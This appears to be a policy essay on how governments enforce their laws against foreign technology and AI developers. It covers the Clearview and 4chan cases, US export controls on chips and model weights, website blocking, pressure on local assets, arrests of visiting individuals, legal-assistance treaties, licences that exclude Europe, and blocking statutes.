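Williams, Church and Butler (2025) held in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* that the law applies to a foreign company that monitors the behaviour of people in the United Kingdom. A company can be monitoring people when its software collects and sorts images so that somebody can later use them to build a profile of a person, even if no human being is watching. The law also covers a company whose work relates to monitoring by its customers. A foreign AI developer that gathers photographs of people in the United Kingdom and sells a tool for tracking them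 would have difficulty avoiding the law.

The ruling did not settle whether Clearview must pay the fine. The judges sent that question back to the lower tribunal. According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), Clearview got permission on 19 December 2025 to take the dispute over jurisdiction to the Court of Appeal. Even if the ICO wins every remaining round, it will still have to find Clearview money that it can collect.

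### Ofcom and 4chan

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, has faced the same difficulty more often. The Online Safety Act 2023 applies to foreign websites with enough of a link to the United Kingdom, including 4chan, an American discussion board. About 1.4 million of 4chan's more than 20 million monthly visitors are in Britain, according to Katten's *Dear Ofcom your case is legally void*, but it has no staff or servers there.

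In April 2025 Ofcom asked 4chan for its assessment of the risk of illegal content, and 4chan did not answer. Ofcom fined the company £20,000 that October and another £520,000 in March 2026, including £450,000 for not using age checks to keep children away from pornography. 4chan replied to the March fine with a picture of a hamster (City AM's *‘Here’s a picture of a hamster’*). Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) also lists daily penalties, which could have brought the total to about £594,000 by June.

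4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had meanwhile sued Ofcom in Washington, arguing that it was violating their right to free speech. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026, because American law generally protects foreign governments and their agencies from lawsuits. He explained that the forums were using the courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield" (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*).

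Judge Contreras also said that if Ofcom asked an American court to collect the fines, the companies could argue that the First Amendment forbids it. American courts have refused to enforce British judgments on that ground before, including a libel award in the 1990s. Contreras added that American courts need not enforce foreign penalties even if they are compatible with the Constitution. He made these remarks in passing, so they do not bind other judges.

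If the European Commission fined an American developer that has no European assets, the developer could object in an American court that the fine is a foreign penalty, even if American courts had already decided that model weights are not speech. No existing treaty would help the Commission. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019, under which countries recognise one another's court decisions, excludes administrative matters, and the United States has not ratified it.

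By October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers under the Act, worth more than £7 million in total. Griffiths (2026), who runs Ofcom's online safety work, reported in a letter to a House of Lords committee that two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2 per cent of the amount imposed. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs on 20 October that the regulator would eventually have to write off fines if foreign courts obstructed it. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, by 4chan's lawyer, Byrne (2026), treats this as an admission that the law cannot be enforced in America. Dawes did not go that far, and Ofcom has begun trying to collect from every provider that missed the payment deadline. Still, the minister Lisa Nandy conceded in September that there was "really a problem" with enforcement (Koopman, 2026, *Lisa Nandy admits 'problem' with Ofcom enforcement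 of online safety rules*).

These figures are weak evidence about the largest AI companies, because Ofcom started with small, risky sites, most of them abroad. Griffiths expects larger firms to pay more readily, because they usually have British assets that bailiffs can seize. Google is in that position, as are OpenAI and Anthropic, which have offices in London. A developer like Moonshot is closer to 4chan's position.

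Foreign rules can change what companies do even when no one pays a fine. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that, of the nine providers that had not paid, four had blocked British users and three had changed nothing. Byrne writes that Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four, all clients of his, refused. He has a reason to stress Ofcom's influence because he wants Congress to act, but his figures are evidence against the idea that Americans can simply ignore Ofcom.

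### American rules on goods made abroad

The United States' foreign direct product rule applies American export controls to items made abroad using certain American technology, software or equipment. The rule does not depend on collecting a fine.

Commerce applies the rule to foreign products that meet two conditions. First, the product, or essential equipment in the factory it comes from, must be the direct result of American technology or software on a specified list. An advanced chip made in Taiwan usually meets this condition, because the factory uses American machines and the designers use American software. Second, the product must be of a listed type and be going to a listed country or customer. A product that meets both conditions is subject to the Export Administration Regulations even if it never enters the United States. Other parts of the regulations determine whether the seller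 needs a licence.

The Huawei case shows how effective this can be. In May 2020 Commerce extended the rule to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American equipment. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made Huawei's best chips, stopped taking Huawei's orders that month and made its last shipments to the company in September. American officials did not have to enter a factory in Taiwan, because TSMC could not replace its American machines and Huawei was only one of its customers.

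The rule has also produced fines that the government could collect. Seagate, a hard-disk maker with large operations in California, kept supplying Huawei and agreed in April 2023 to pay $300 million. Commerce also imposed a suspended order that would have cut the company off from American exports for five years.

### Weights trained abroad on American chips

In January 2025 the Biden administration applied the same idea to AI models. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025) describes a new foreign direct product rule for the closed weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule accompanied ECCN 4E091, the control list's short-lived entry for weights. It treated weights as a product of the data-centre chips used to train them, just as the earlier rule treated chips as a product of the factory machines used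 to make them.

Suppose a developer in Abu Dhabi has trained a closed model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations on Nvidia chips and wants to send the weights to a company in Brazil. The table compares this transfer with the export of a chip.

| Question | Advanced chip made in Taiwan for a buyer in Beijing | Weights trained in Abu Dhabi for a company in Brazil, under the 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| What American contribution matters? | Factory equipment and design software | Controlled chips made with American technology |
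| Is the product of a listed type? | Yes | Yes, because the model is closed and above 10²⁶ operations |
| Does the destination matter? | Yes, and China is covered | Little, since the licence requirement was worldwide |
| What happens? | The seller needs an American licence | The developer needs an American licence and would probably not get one |

The United States claims jurisdiction here even though the developer, its computers and its customer are all outside the country. The only connection is that American technology went into the chips. A government can accept territory and nationality as grounds for jurisdiction without accepting that a product remains subject to the law of its maker's country forever.

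Commerce would also have had trouble noticing a breach. A shipment of chips passes through warehouses and customs, but the developer could have sent the weights to Brazil over the internet in a few hours. Commerce would have had to learn of it from the Brazilian company, an employee or a cloud provider. The entry also exempted published weights, so the developer could have escaped the rule by publishing them.

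The developer might have complied anyway, because it would want Nvidia's next chips. If Commerce caught it breaking the rules, it could refuse licences for those chips and bar American companies from supplying the developer. The threat means much less to a company that the United States already refuses to supply. Huawei had little American supply left to lose after 2020, and in 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made in China. A Chinese developer that trained a model on smuggled chips would be in a similar position.

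This control on weights ended with the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule, but a country whose products are hard to replace could still use the method. For AI chips, that mainly means the United States, though the Netherlands and Japan have some leverage through their chip-making machines. If Italy or Australia wrote an identical rule, hardly anyone abroad would need to obey it.

### Blocking a website

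Every government can order its own internet providers to block a foreign site. Byrne, who rejects Ofcom's authority over 4chan, accepts that Britain has a sovereign right to do this. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom must ask a court for the blocking order. The court can also order payment and advertising companies to stop serving the site in Britain.

According to Griffiths, Ofcom can apply for a blocking order only while a site is breaking the rules. A site that blocks British users is no longer breaking them, even though it could let those users back in the next day. Ofcom also cannot have a site blocked for leaving a fine unpaid. Griffiths suggested that Parliament allow orders in advance and orders for unpaid fines. He also wants the law to make clear that courts can issue "dynamic" orders, which would cover new copies of a blocked site without another hearing. That change would matter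 most for model weights, since anyone can host a copy.

Blocking works reasonably well against a hosted model, because customers have to connect each time they use it. It works less well against downloadable weights, because a user needs to download them only once. On a connection of 100 megabits a second, a user could download Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes in about 31 hours, through a VPN if necessary, and then pass copies to friends on a disk. Some files also have no single website to block. After Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in 2023, the weights spread through BitTorrent, where users download pieces of a file from one another.

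Encryption normally hides from an internet provider which page a person is visiting, so a government that blocked Hugging Face to suppress one model would also cut its researchers off from every other model on the site. China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, and developers there use ModelScope or unofficial mirrors. Chinese companies still publish their models on Hugging Face.

### Local money and foreign travel

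A block is more likely to make a company comply if the company wants to come back. In August 2024 X closed its Brazilian office in a dispute with a Supreme Court judge, Alexandre de Moraes, over orders to suspend accounts. Moraes had the site blocked and threatened people who accessed it through a VPN with fines of 50,000 reais a day. He also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company that Elon Musk controls along with X. By October X had appointed a legal representative, obeyed the orders and paid 28.6 million reais, about $5 million, and Moraes let it return.

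The seizure was legally disputed, since Starlink was a separate company that had not disobeyed the original orders. But Brazil got X to comply, as Ofcom could not do with 4chan, because X had millions of Brazilian users and Musk had another business there. A developer that gives away weights and sells nothing in Brazil could have stayed out of the country instead of complying.

A government can also arrest people from abroad when they visit. In July 2001 FBI agents arrested the Russian programmer Dmitry Sklyarov in Las Vegas, where he had given a talk about the weak protection of electronic books. He had helped write a program that removed Adobe's protection, and his employer, ElcomSoft, had sold it over the internet from Moscow. The program appears to have been legal in Russia, but American law banned its sale. Prosecutors released Sklyarov in exchange for his testimony and tried the company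 instead. In December 2002 a jury acquitted ElcomSoft, apparently because jurors were not convinced that the company had meant to break the law.

If Congress made it a crime to release certain weights, a researcher who published them in Hangzhou would risk arrest by attending a conference in California. That threat would have some influence, since AI researchers travel a great deal. The privacy group noyb had travel in mind when it filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers in October 2025. But the person has to come, because many countries, including China and France, do not normally extradite their own citizens, and extradition treaties generally require the act to be a crime in both places.

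### Asking another government

If the person stays in their own country, a government can ask that country for help. Under mutual legal assistance treaties, police and courts in one country obtain evidence, or sometimes seize property, at another's request. A review that President Obama ordered in 2013 found that the United States took an average of about ten months to answer such requests. That can be fast enough for a murder trial, but thousands of people can copy a file in that time.

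The two countries' laws also have to match to some extent. If Britain brings its ban on tools for making child abuse images into force, it may ask the United States to seize a server that holds such a tool. American officials could act readily if the server also held illegal photographs. If it held only the tool, they would have to identify an American crime that covered it, and federal law has no obvious equivalent of the British offence.

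Since October 2022, an agreement with the United States has let British police skip this process and demand data directly from American companies in serious crime investigations. The data could help police find out who uploaded a model, but the agreement doesn't give them the power to have the model deleted.

Governments could go further and agree to ban the same things. The nearest existing arrangement for software is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries coordinate their export controls on weapons and on civilian goods with military uses. Each country applies the agreed lists through its own law. The members decide by consensus, so Russia, which is a member, has a veto. China is not a member. The lists also exclude software in the public domain, so adding model weights to them would not restrict open-weight models unless the members changed that exclusion.

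### Licences that leave out Europe

Some developers adjust to foreign law without being ordered to. In December 2024 the Chinese company Tencent released HunyuanVideo, an open-weight model that makes videos. Its licence does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea, and forbids use of the model there. Regulation is the most likely reason. Meta had openly blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment before it left Europeans out of its Llama 3.2 licence.

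Nobody had ordered either company to do this. European law had changed what they were willing to offer, much as the Online Safety Act led some websites to block users in Britain. Anyone in Lyon can still download HunyuanVideo. A business there would hesitate to build a product on it because Tencent could sue, but hobbyists have little reason to care about that and criminals have none. The exclusion may therefore keep the model from the users who least concern European regulators.

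### Retaliation and blocking laws

Critics of laws that reach abroad argue that other countries will retaliate in kind. Smith (2026) observes in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* that American politicians already accuse the United Kingdom and the EU of overreach. In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States for what it called censorship. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act. Two bills before Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would let Americans sue foreign regulators over their orders and would remove the immunity that protected Ofcom in Judge Contreras's court.

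Other governments have also resisted American rules that apply abroad. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies that were American-owned or used American technology from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The French government ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, an American company, to deliver its compressors anyway, and the United States promptly cut the subsidiary off from American exports. Britain used a statute made for such disputes to forbid certain companies to obey the American rules. President Reagan lifted the sanctions that November.

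Laws that forbid companies to obey a foreign government are called blocking statutes. The EU has had one since 1996, and in 2018 extended it to renewed American sanctions on Iran. The French oil company Total still left Iran that year because it could not do without American banks and investors. A blocking statute is therefore weak protection when a company needs the other country's market more, but it can make it impossible for a company to obey both countries' laws. Google could obey Canada because no American law required it to show Datalink's websites. If Congress forbade American hosts to remove files on foreign orders, Hugging Face would have to break either American or French law when France ordered it to remove a file.

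Supporters of wide claims reply that a country may protect its own people from harm that starts elsewhere. This is a good answer for a law limited to local users. Britain's Online Safety Act does not require a platform to restrict what people in other countries see, according to RPC's *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act* (2026), and 1.4 million British visitors a month are a substantial connection. 4chan could have met its British duties without changing anything for Americans.

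The answer is harder to apply to model weights. A copy anywhere can harm people in France, so France can honestly claim that only worldwide removal would protect them. But every other government can make the same claim. China, for example, could cite its Data Security Law to demand the deletion of an American model that explains how to get around Chinese censorship. France would have to show the United States why it should help with France's order but not China's. It could do that for a model that hacks into power stations, because American power stations would be in danger too.
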